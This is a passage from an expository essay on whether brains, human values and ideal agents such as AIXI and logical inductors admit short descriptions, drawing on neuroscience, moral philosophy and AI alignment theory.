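Neuroscientists might also find a mess because their methods are poor. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) checked this by applying standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. The 6502 ran the Apple I, and a near-identical version ran an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip and mapped all 3,510 of its transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly while it started up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

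The simulation let researchers remove one transistor at a time, the equivalent of a very precise brain injury. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected only one or two games. Each of these is part of some simple, general operation, such as adding two digits, that one game needed and another did not. A researcher who saw only the results of the removals might wrongly conclude that some transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

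Other methods misled in similar ways. Some transistors switched more often when the last pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, although they had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in parts of the chip showed rhythms like those in brains, but the chip's rhythms were only by-products of the computation. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions found some real connections and missed others. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These matches were correct, but they did not explain how the chip works.

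An engineering student can explain how the chip works in a few sentences. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out on numbers held in a few registers, and moves on to the next. None of the methods came close to producing this description, even with complete and noiseless data.

The method of study can therefore make a system look messier than it is. The experiment also shows a weakness in the test suggested by the fruit fly's stripes, in which researchers alter one part and check whether one ability changes or many. A part that seems to serve a single ability may belong to a general mechanism that the other tests did not use. Jonas and Kording note that experiments on isolated operations, such as repeating one sum, might have been more informative than experiments on whole games.

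The chip does not show that brains have a hidden simplicity, however. A small team designed it over a few years, with separate modules that other engineers could understand. Brains evolved without any need to be tidy in this way, and Jonas and Kording themselves warn against generalising too far from processors.

### Decisions across the whole brain

Laboratories usually record from a few brain regions they expect to be important, which is another way a method can shape the result. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between many research groups, tried to avoid this by recording from almost the whole brain during the same task. Mice saw a faint pattern on the left or right of a screen and turned a small wheel to centre it, for a reward of water. The pattern appeared on one side 80% of the time for a while, then the likelier side switched without warning. When the pattern was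 invisible, the mice still chose correctly 58.7% of the time by using what they had learned about the likelier side.

In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) reported recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. The recordings covered 621,733 units in 279 brain areas, and 75,708 of the units were clearly single neurons. In the tenth of a second after the pattern appeared, only 0.5% of neurons distinguished left from right. In the tenth of a second before the wheel moved, 4% signalled which way the mouse was about to turn it. These neurons were spread over the cortex, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, and some of the strongest signals came from the hindbrain, far from the areas that most research on decisions had examined. The researchers could work out the wheel's speed from 163 of the 201 regions they analysed.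 They could tell whether the mouse had just received a reward from nearly all of them, though much of the reward signal may reflect licking.

A companion paper, *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (2025), found signals of which side the mice expected the image to appear on in at least 20% to 30% of brain regions, including early visual areas. The spread of these signals fits better with loops in which many areas together combine evidence and expectations than with the simplest account, in which the brain processes the image first and adds expectations only at the point of decision.

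*Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* (Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues, 2024) had reported something similar in mice that watched for changes in an ambiguous image. After training, small groups of neurons in most brain areas accumulated evidence. By contrast, *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice* (Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2024) reported more specialisation among cortical areas in mice that listened to tones. The auditory cortex encoded the sound regardless of expected rewards, and the secondary motor cortex encoded the choice.

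These maps are hard to reconcile with a Swiss army knife model in which each tool has its own place in the brain. They are compatible with one computation shared by many areas, but also with many overlapping mechanisms. As the microprocessor showed, a signal's presence in a region does not mean that the region uses it. Earlier experimenters sometimes silenced a region with strong decision signals and saw little change in behaviour. *Open Data In Neurophysiology* also notes that analysing the laboratory's data with different methods can meaningfully change the conclusions.

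### The free-energy principle

The boldest proposal for a single principle comes from the British neuroscientist Karl Friston. Since the mid-2000s Friston has argued that perception, learning and action all minimise one quantity, called variational free energy. For an observation *o* with possible causes *s*, it is

F = Σ *q*(*s*) ln [*q*(*s*) / *p*(*o*, *s*)] = −ln *p*(*o*) + D.

Here *p* is the organism's model of how causes produce observations, and *q* is its current belief about the cause. The term −ln *p*(*o*), called surprise, is large when the observation *o* is improbable under the model. D measures how far *q* is from the belief that the laws of probability would give, and is never negative.

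Suppose a mouse hears a rustle. In its model, there is a 90% chance that only the wind is about and a 10% chance that a cat is. The probability of a rustle is 20% with wind and 80% with a cat. The total probability of a rustle is therefore 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, so the surprise is −ln 0.26, or about 1.35. If the mouse thinks a cat and the wind are equally likely, its free energy is 1.43. If it changes its belief in a cat to 0.08 / 0.26, or 31%, D falls to zero and free energy falls to 1.35, the lowest it can reach by changing its belief alone. This calculation is easy to do directly with two causes, but a brain faces countless possible causes, and reducing free energy step by step is a way to approximate the answer.

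An animal can also reduce free energy by changing what it observes, which Friston calls active inference. In these models, an animal's preferences are expectations, and there is no separate reward to maximise. A mammal's model gives a high probability to a body temperature near 37°C, so being cold is surprising, and the animal shivers or looks for shelter. Friston and colleagues have proposed that dopamine signals confidence in a course of action rather than an error in predicted reward.

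Friston makes an even more general claim, that anything maintaining a boundary with its surroundings over time, including a single cell, behaves as if it were minimising free energy.

Critics asked why an animal that avoids surprise doesn't settle in a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston and his colleagues answered that a mouse's model includes regular meals, so an empty room soon becomes very surprising. This solves the puzzle but raises a more serious objection. If a theorist may choose the expectations after seeing the behaviour, a mouse that stays and a mouse that leaves both minimise free energy. Utility theory gained the same flexibility when theorists explained Allais's choices by adding regret as an outcome.

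Friston accepts that nobody can falsify the free energy principle, and compares it with the principle of least action, from which physicists derive equations of motion. On this view, experiments test particular models of how brains minimise free energy. Takuya Isomura and colleagues, including Friston, tested one such model in 2023 with rat neurons in a dish. They stimulated the neurons with signals from two hidden sources, fitted the model to the early responses, and predicted how the network would change as it learned to tell the sources apart. The predictions were fairly accurate, which is good evidence for the model, but other learning rules might have predicted the same changes.

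One weakness in the comparison with physics is that nobody has a short formula for an animal's expectations. Least action becomes a precise theory once physicists write down a short formula for the system in question, and a few such formulas cover an enormous range of cases. The mathematics may also be less general than Friston claimed. In 2022 Miguel Aguilera and colleagues examined very simple systems and found that the conditions for Friston's principle held only in a narrow range of parameters, which living things would rarely fall within.

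The companion study found that expectations are widespread in the mouse brain. This fits Friston's picture, but it also fits many other theories in which brains combine evidence with expectations. In all the active inference models, someone has to specify the animal's preferences before the calculation can start, and the principle does not determine them.

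## Whether human values have a short description, 1992 to 2026

Friston's principle and expected utility theory both take preferences as given. Many human preferences have an evolutionary history. Natural selection favours a single quantity, roughly the number of copies of a gene that reach later generations. People plainly want things other than to maximise that quantity, so it can't serve as a short description of their values.

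### Drives as proxies for fitness

In 1992 the psychologists Cosmides and Tooby, who compared the mind to a Swiss army knife, argued that selection can only leave people with mechanisms that tended to help their ancestors reproduce. Selection works over many generations, so it can't adjust what one person does on a particular afternoon. Someone salts their eggs because they like the taste, not because they want more children, and that liking helped people who had few sources of salt. Cosmides and Tooby doubted that psychologists would ever find a few laws of the mind comparable to Maxwell's equations. They expected to find general principles instead in the theory of how selection builds each mechanism.

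Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, applied this argument to values in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). No animal brain could work out that eating fat in autumn leads to offspring the next summer, and people have understood natural selection for less than two centuries. So evolution produced brains that find fat rewarding, rather than brains that eat and mate in order to increase fitness. The reward is a proxy for fitness, because it comes soon after the behaviour and used to go along with having more descendants. Animals accumulated many such proxies, for food, sex, nests, allies and much else. Yudkowsky described this as one goal splintering into "a thousand shards of desire". When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get what they already found rewarding, which is why people who understand evolution still use contraception.

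Human values may need a long description even though the process that shaped them has a short one. The genome puts a rough upper limit of 775 megabytes on the innate part (about 3.1 billion bases at two bits each), and only some of the genome affects the brain. An adult's values also depend on decades of experience. The evolutionary argument gives good reason to expect many drives, but it does not establish how many, or whether a simpler account could explain most of what people care about.

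### The complexity of value

The page *Complexity of value* on Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to found, turns the idea into a thesis about AI. The thesis is that if programmers had to write down an AI's goal in full, and the AI could not learn more from people afterwards, any goal with acceptable results would contain a great deal of information.

Arbital contrasts values with knowledge. Learning facts has a simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. Brains that evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes had enough of this core to discover general relativity. If values have no such core, an AI that behaves well on three kinds of moral problem may still behave badly on a fourth.

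The main evidence against a short description is the variety of things people seem to value for their own sake. The philosopher William Frankena listed life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, adventure and many more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, almost every philosopher who has written on the question would find their own answer somewhere on the list. People seem to value freedom separately from happiness, which is a reason not to shorten the list by treating freedom as only a means to happiness. A little more freedom often makes people happier, but someone who cared only about happiness and had unlimited power would fill the world with brains fixed at maximum pleasure, which need no freedom, and most people find this prospect horrible.

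Even a single human value is hard to define. In Arbital's example, a programmer asks for worthwhile happiness, and the AI proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After a correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a perfect simulation. The programmer objects that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each of the programmer's answers adds a requirement that did not follow from the previous ones.

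Arbital adds that value is fragile, meaning that a goal with 95% of the right definition might achieve none of the value. If an AI understood everything about a good life except that somebody has to be conscious to live it, it would produce nothing worth having. The argument is persuasive when consciousness is left out, but much less so when, say, adventure is. The argument also assumes that the AI is enormously powerful and that nobody can correct it.

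A complicated goal is not necessarily hard for a machine to learn. Arbital compares defining worthwhile happiness by hand to writing a rule that recognises cats in pictures, which it calls impossible. Neural networks have since learned to recognise cats without anyone writing such a rule. Supporters of the thesis accept that AI systems should learn values from people, but worry that the examples will leave some important detail ambiguous.

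One commenter on the Arbital page doubts that complexity makes much practical difference. Even if everyone agreed that only diamond was good, nobody would want to commit irrevocably to one definition of diamond, so developers would still need a system they could correct. The reply is that complexity matters even for modest instructions, because an AI told to paint all the cars pink must know not to cover the galaxy with pink cars.

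### Innate drives and a general learner

The neuroscience researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed a shorter account of where this variety comes from. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he divides the brain into two systems. A "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90% of the brain, starts with random connections and learns from experience. A "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified rules that make pain bad, and make food good when one is hungry. According to *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, all human desires, even those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from these innate drives.

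It is hard to explain how genes could produce a desire for justice. A person's concept of a friend forms during life, somewhere in the learning subsystem, and the genes can't specify where, so they can't simply contain a rule that makes a friend's happiness feel good. Byrnes looks for simpler triggers that could have a similar effect, and in *Social drives 1* he groups the results into clusters such as "Sympathy Reward" and "Approval Reward". The same drive can have different consequences. Someone who feels bad when others suffer may help them, or may learn to stop thinking of them as people.

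This would make the description of human values considerably shorter, but it would not reduce them to an equation. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the steering subsystem as a fixed set of rules "hand-coded" by evolution. A 2023 atlas of the mouse brain identified about 5,300 cell types, with an especially large share in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. So the drives may be complex even if the general learner is simple. Byrnes's account of the social drives is also still a sketch.

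If Byrnes is right, programmers who want an AI with humanlike values could try to copy the drives instead of listing the values. But the same drives produce both kindness and cruelty in people, and an AI would have a very different upbringing.

### Morality as cooperation

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry also proposes a few generators, though only for morality. He argues that moral rules solve problems of cooperation, and that game theory predicts which problems there are. The theory of kin selection implies that relatives will help one another, and repeated exchanges reward people who return favours. Curry predicts that people will consider seven kinds of behaviour good: helping relatives, being loyal to one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing resources fairly and respecting property.

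In 2019 Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse checked this against anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies. They found 962 passages that made a moral judgement about one of the seven behaviours, and in 961 of them people considered it good. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people admired open theft as a sign of dominance. A computer analysis of another 196 societies, published in 2024, again found most of the seven in most societies. These results are strong evidence that people widely approve of the seven behaviours, but they cannot show that morality contains nothing else, because the researchers searched only for the behaviours on their list.

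Curry and colleagues also suggested that the seven elements combine. For example, family loyalty and reciprocity give blood revenge, and fairness and property give queuing. The researchers found an example of each of the 21 possible pairs, though examples are easy to find when the search can cover all of human culture. Counting single elements and larger combinations as well gives 2⁷ − 1 = 127 possibilities, so a short list could generate many moral ideas.

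The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham have a different list. Their moral foundations theory originally had five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. With Brian Nosek, they reported in 2009 that American liberals relied mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives weighted all five more equally. Haidt and Graham drew their list from evolutionary research and anthropologists' accounts of virtues, and they expected it to change. In 2023 they and their colleagues split fairness into equality and proportionality. Curry objects that without an underlying theory, they cannot predict what belongs on the list. His own theory makes such predictions possible, but it has trouble explaining sanctity, because many people feel strongly about taboos on food or sex that have no obvious connection with cooperation.

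Both theories leave out most of what Frankena listed, such as beauty and knowledge, because they concern only morality. They also do not settle conflicts between values. A manager choosing between hiring a brother and hiring a better candidate must weigh family against fairness, and societies differ on which should win. An AI developer could use either list to check for omissions, but would need another source for the weights.

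### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner start from learning instead. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, describes their view that values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making", which they call shards. For example, when a friend smiles at a person's joke, the smile is rewarding, and the person's brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit the friend. After many such events, the person has a friendship shard that favours seeing friends.

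Pope and Turner describe how this might begin with a baby who likes juice. At first the baby learns only to grab juice that is in front of it. Once it has some idea of where things are, it can learn to turn around for juice behind it, because turning comes before grabbing and the reward strengthens both. Later it learns to plan, and different shards in effect add points to different plans. If the juice shard adds 3 points to one plan and the friendship shard adds 2 to another, the child goes for the juice. In a playground full of friends, the friendship shard might add 5, and the child would choose the other plan.

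Yudkowsky's essay also uses the word "shard", but for drives that evolution built over many generations. Pope and Turner's shards form during one person's life, from rewards that may be fairly simple. Their theory also implies that people come to value friends and juice, not the reward itself. An AI developer could therefore use a reward that captures human values imperfectly, but would need to know which course of training produces good shards.

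Richard Ngo complains that shard theory is not yet a theory, or even a hypothesis. He thinks it mostly restates the common assumption that neural networks are collections of heuristics. In his view, the interesting question is how such a collection becomes an agent that consistently pursues large goals, as when someone who cares about the people they know ends up a utilitarian. This matters for safety because an AI with many mild values today could later become a single-minded maximiser. Turner replied that he had once written about the question but got stuck and burned out before getting past the basics. Even *Shard Theory*, a sympathetic overview, describes it as a "research program". Until someone specifies how strongly each shard influences decisions in each context, shard theory can fit nearly any behaviour.

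Other critics object that twin studies find political attitudes and personality to be partly heritable, which suggests that genes affect values more directly than shard theory allows. Turner answers that mathematical ability is heritable too, although nobody thinks the genome contains mathematics. Genes could affect how easily a person learns something without specifying what they learn. This is a fair reply, but it also means that heritability is weak evidence for either account over the other.

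Shard theory also explains little about how people acquire values from one another. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli, 2025) combines learning from rewards with imitation. When a society changes, rewards push people towards new values, while imitation keeps the old ones from disappearing too quickly.

### Single principles and plural duties

Moral philosophers have argued about the same question for much longer, though they usually ask what people ought to value. Jeremy Bentham thought pleasure and the absence of pain were the only things good in themselves, and that the right action is the one producing the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. If he was right, the goal of a beneficial AI could be stated in one sentence, though pleasure would still have to be defined.

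W. D. Ross, a Scottish philosopher, rejected theories that count only good results in *The Right and the Good* (1930). Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else, with all other effects equal. These theories require breaking the promise, and Ross thought this was clearly wrong. He listed seven duties, including keeping promises, repairing harm one has done, showing gratitude and not injuring others. Each should be followed unless a stronger duty outweighs it, so someone who has promised to meet a friend should still stop to help the victims of an accident. Ross held that no general rule ranks these duties.

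Ross's list of duties is short, but people have to judge how strong each duty is in each case. If those judgements follow no rule, most of the description length of morality goes to specifying them. A developer who agreed with Ross would want an AI to learn from many judgements about particular cases instead of from the list alone.

Bernard Williams went further in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He saw no reason why ethical life should reduce to a few ideas just because scientists prefer economical theories. Concepts such as courage and cruelty carry detail that "good" and "right" lack, and Williams thought people already had too few ethical ideas to throw any away. In an earlier essay, he discussed a man who can save either his wife or another person from drowning, but not both. Williams wrote that a man who first checks whether morality permits him to favour his wife has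 "one thought too many".

Defenders of a single principle reply that intuitions are often prejudices, and that people should be less sure of their own because earlier generations were confident that slavery was acceptable. On this view, a theory should correct some intuitions, so conflicting with them does not refute it. But such a theory would not describe what people value now, and an AI that followed it would do things most people oppose.

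### Arrhenius's theorem

Some intuitions cannot all be part of any consistent theory, short or long. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems about how to compare populations of different sizes. One of the simplest uses three conditions:

- Dominance: if two populations are the same size, everyone within each is equally well off, and the people in the first are better off than those in the second, the first is better.
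- Quantity: a slight loss in welfare can always be made up for by enough additional people, as long as their lives are still worth living.
- Quality: there is some population of people with excellent lives that is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.

Suppose an excellent life has a welfare of 100, and lives at 1 and 2 are barely worth living. The proof starts with the excellent population from the quality condition. By the quantity condition, some larger population at 99 is at least as good. Some still larger population at 98 is at least as good as that, and so on down to a population of *N* people at 1. By dominance, *N* people at 2 are better than *N* people at 1, so they are better than the starting population too. The quality condition rules this out, so no ranking satisfies all three conditions.

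The proof assumes that "at least as good as" is transitive and that a finite number of small steps leads from excellent lives to poor ones. Some philosophers question the second assumption. Others give up the quality condition and accept what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population of barely worthwhile lives is better than a population of excellent ones. In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists argued that avoiding this conclusion should no longer be the central goal of population ethics. Arrhenius has also proved theorems with weaker conditions, which are harder to reject.

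Ranking populations by total welfare is a short theory that violates only the quality condition, so the theorem does not show that values are complicated. But no utility function, however detailed, fits all three intuitions. A developer whose AI might affect how many people ever live would have to override one of them or leave the question open.

### Inferring values from behaviour

If nobody can write values down, an AI might work them out by watching what people do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that behaviour alone is not enough, even if the AI favours simple explanations.

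They split a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = *p*(R). Suppose Anna always takes an apple when someone offers her an apple or a slice of cake. At least three explanations fit:

| Anna's planner | Reward for apple | Reward for cake | What she takes | What a helpful AI would buy |
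|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | +1 | −1 | apple | apple |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | +1 | apple | cake |
| Takes the apple whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | apple | either |

The trick in the second row works for anyone. Define the reversed planner −*p* as the one that does with any reward what *p* would do with its opposite. Then

(−*p*)(−R) = *p*(R) = π,

so a person who competently pursues R behaves exactly like one who perversely pursues −R. Watching Anna for longer does not help, because the proof already assumes that the AI knows what she would do in every situation. And whatever the AI does on her behalf, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes the loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

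When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. But reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a short extra instruction, so the two explanations have nearly the same description length. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the explanation in the third row is simpler than any realistic account of a person, which would have to include the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support this part of the argument with examples but don't prove it. The result also assumes an ordinary programming language, since one could design a language in which the realistic account was the shortest.

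People nevertheless guess each other's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what mistakes they make, and that an AI needs such assumptions too. If it assumes that people usually pick the food they prefer, it can rule out the second and third explanations of Anna's choice. But that assumption may be wrong about Anna if she loves cake and is on a diet, and then somebody has to decide whether the craving or the diet counts as what she really wants. An AI that starts with a mistaken assumption could become very confident about the wrong values.

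Looking inside a person's head might supply some of the missing information. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that her hand is better. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and think, based on his confident play, that his hand is better. An observer who knew what each of her thoughts was about could tell which explanation was right.

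In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala proposes defining values as mental representations that encode the brain's estimates of future reward. Research on dopamine gives this definition some scientific basis. But a heroin addict's brain may predict a very large reward from the next dose, and no recording of its neurons can establish that an AI should supply it.

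## Formal theories of the ideal agent, 2000 to 2025

Expected utility theory does not specify which beliefs or preferences an agent should have. Savage's axioms require an agent's probabilities to be consistent, but an agent that is 99% sure the moon is made of cheese can satisfy them. Around 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a stricter theory. It still takes the goal as given, in the form of a reward, but it specifies what the agent should believe and do in any world that a computer could simulate.

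### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Hutter started from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Suppose we want to predict the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s. Solomonoff's method uses every computer program that would have printed the string so far, and discards any that gets a later digit wrong. It gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. If only two programs fitted the string, a 20-bit one that prints 1 next and a 23-bit one that prints 0, the method would give odds of 8 to 1 that the next digit is 1.

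Solomonoff's method makes the old advice to prefer simple explanations precise. According to *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), if some computable process generates the digits and a predictor that knows the true probabilities from the start makes E errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most E errors plus a multiple of √E.

Hutter's agent, AIXI (the name combines AI with the Greek letter xi), adds actions and rewards. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it in one line:

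a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q: U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

At each step *k*, the agent takes an action a_k and then receives an observation o_k and a reward r_k, until the last step, *m*. U, the reference machine, is a computer that can run any program. Each program *q* represents a possible world. It takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The last sum adds up the weights of all the worlds that would produce a particular history, including everything that has happened so far. The square brackets hold the total reward still to come. The alternating Σ and max signs represent planning. The agent averages over what the world might do at each future step and assumes it will pick the best action each time.

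Suppose two programs fit everything an agent has seen, one 100 bits long and the other 102. The shorter program gets four times the weight of the longer one, so the weights are 80% and 20%. Under both programs, the left lever pays 1. The right lever pays nothing under the shorter program and 3 under the longer one. With one step left, the agent should pull the left lever, because the right one pays only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 on average. With ten steps left, it should try the right lever once. It will earn 30 in total if that lever pays and 9 if it has to go back to the left one. That averages 13.2, compared with 10 for never trying. The formula produces this exploration without a separate rule for it.

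AIXI is optimal by two standards. Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its average reward over all computable worlds, with simpler worlds given more weight, and AIXI gets the highest score by construction. It is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does better in one world without doing worse in another. Neither standard implies that AIXI is good at anything in particular. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in worlds that have nothing to do with driving, but nobody would want to ride in a car that AIXI drives, because it starts out with no knowledge of Earth.

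No computer can run AIXI. Some programs run forever without printing anything, and no general procedure can identify them all, so a computer cannot determine when it has finished adding up the weights. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes a version that considers only programs of up to *l* bits and gives each *t* steps. Its running time is proportional to t × 2^l, and for programs of just 125 bytes (1,000 bits), 2^l is about 10³⁰¹. Cruder approximations have learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker from rewards alone. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats AIXI as an upper bound on intelligence, which is probably its proper role. Hutter expected models of human intelligence to be messy, and argued only that ideal rational behaviour has a simple description.

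### A bad choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the reference machine. The choice of machine hardly matters for prediction, because changing it adds only a limited number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice does matter for AIXI by constructing machines on which the agent fails.

Leike and Hutter choose one of these machines to make AIXI follow an arbitrary rule. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly. The rule gets every third digit right and the others wrong, so following it averages about 0.33, while guessing at random would average 0.5. On the chosen machine, a very short program describes a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the rule but gives no reward after the first deviation. If this world has 91% of the weight, deviating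 yields at most 0.09 on average, so AIXI follows the rule. As long as it does, this world looks exactly like the normal one, so no evidence ever reduces the 91%.

Prediction is safer because a predictor sees the next digit whatever it guessed, whereas an agent learns only about the actions it takes.

By the same method, Leike and Hutter showed that an AIXI with the wrong machine can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible intelligence score. They also proved that every way of behaving is Pareto optimal, because there is always some world in which it earns more reward than the alternatives. Pareto optimality therefore doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other agent, and whether AIXI is optimal by intelligence score depends on the choice of machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a case in which the time-limited version of AIXI never acts.

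Leike and Hutter call these contrived machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. A designer could insist on a machine whose programs are easy to translate to and from some standard machine, but would then have to choose the standard. Forcing the agent to explore helps in the long run, but it means trying actions that the agent expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. AIXI rests on few principles and applies very widely, but its good behaviour depends on the choice of machine, which had looked harmless.

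### Is efficient intelligence simple too?

AIXI shows that intelligence can have a short description if computing power is unlimited. Real minds have limited computing power and must use it efficiently. In 2010 Salamon and colleagues asked whether efficient intelligence also follows from simple principles, or needs new techniques for each kind of problem.

Part of their answer came from the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s. Suppose a program is given three binary digits and has to predict the fourth. There are 16 possible strings of four digits, and any rule gets the fourth digit right in exactly 8 of them. A rule can beat chance only if some strings are more likely than others. General intelligence is therefore possible only in a world where many tasks share some regularity, and a learner has to guess what that regularity is. Solomonoff's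 weights are one such guess, since they give more probability to worlds with short programs.

If intelligence is simple, evolution should be able to increase it by adding more of the same brain tissue. Brain size does correlate with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. Complex learning also evolved separately in cephalopods (such as octopuses), crows, parrots, elephants and primates, so it may be fairly easy to reach from their flatworm-like common ancestor. Neither finding is decisive, because bigger brains might just have room for more tricks, and the first nervous systems may have required a very unlikely coincidence.

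Other evidence was mixed. People are very good at seeing and navigating but struggle with long mental arithmetic, which suggests specialised abilities, but they can also use those abilities for new purposes, such as picturing an abstract problem. Human societies became more capable through both general inventions, such as the scientific method, and specific ones, such as potato farming. AI had likewise benefited from both Bayesian networks, a general tool, and PageRank, Google's formula for ranking web pages. Salamon and colleagues concluded that the evidence weakly favoured simplicity, but called this conclusion extremely preliminary.

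The question is still unsettled. Neural networks are hard to interpret, which fits the view that intelligence is complicated. But they improved largely because engineers scaled them up, as the argument from brain size would predict if intelligence were simple.

The economist Robin Hanson sees intelligence as something like a large toolbox. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that minds become capable mainly by accumulating useful content, much as economies grow through many small innovations, and that their overall architecture matters less. He praised Cyc for taking this approach. On this view, there is no formula for intelligence to discover. Cyc's disappointing results count against writing the content by hand, but not against the importance of content. Language models owe much of their ability to the enormous amount of text they learn from, as Hanson would expect. But a short learning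 rule extracted that content, so their success doesn't favour the toolbox view over Hutter's.

### Logical induction

MIRI's agent foundations programme looked for simple mathematical accounts of goals, beliefs and decisions before anyone tried to build very capable systems. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) suggests that engineers could build more reliable systems if they could relate their heuristics to an ideal algorithm, as chess programmers can relate theirs to Shannon's exhaustive search of the game tree. AIXI could not be that ideal, because it has unlimited computing power and is not part of the world it acts on.

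*Logical Induction* deals with limited computing power. In ordinary probability theory, if one statement implies another, the implied statement must be at least as probable. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, this follows from basic arithmetic, so anyone who is certain of basic arithmetic must also be certain about the digit, even before calculating it. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a standard for the beliefs people hold while they are still working something out.

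"Logical Induction" describes a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents represents a 30% degree of belief. Each day a slow process publishes more theorems, and traders place orders. A trader can follow any strategy that a program can compute in polynomial time, which means that its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

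The market meets the logical induction criterion if no such trader can exploit it, that is, make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50 and gains 50 cents every day from then on, so the market fails. The criterion weakens the ban on Dutch books, because an agent only has to resist bookmakers whose computing time is limited.

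Garrabrant and colleagues also found an algorithm that meets the criterion. It combines all the permitted traders into one fund, gives each a budget, and searches every day for prices at which the fund can gain almost nothing. No price would be stable for a statement such as "my price today is below 50 cents" if traders bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 or above. The algorithm therefore requires orders to change smoothly with the price, so that between a price at which traders buy and one at which they sell, there is a price at which they do neither.

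The criterion guarantees many properties of the prices. In the limit, they obey the laws of probability, and every theorem has a price of $1. If an efficient program can generate a series of theorems, the market eventually prices each one highly as it comes up, even if its proof takes far longer to find. If no trader can predict the digits of pi better than chance, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as *n* grows. The market also comes to price claims about its own current prices accurately, and it gives more weight to its future prices than to its present ones.

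None of these guarantees comes with a useful deadline, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no general deadline is possible. Suppose a program could compute how long the market needs to bring the price of any theorem within any chosen distance of $1. Another program could then decide whether any given statement is provable, by searching for a proof while checking whether the price has missed any of these deadlines. But no program can decide this for all statements of arithmetic. The algorithm also has a running time that Garrabrant and colleagues call "abysmal", and it cannot concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision.

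*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of research on uncertainty about logic. Logical induction is MIRI's strongest result and a good example of a clean theory of ideal belief, because much follows from one criterion. But an engineer cannot use it to calculate what a particular system will believe.

### Agents inside their world

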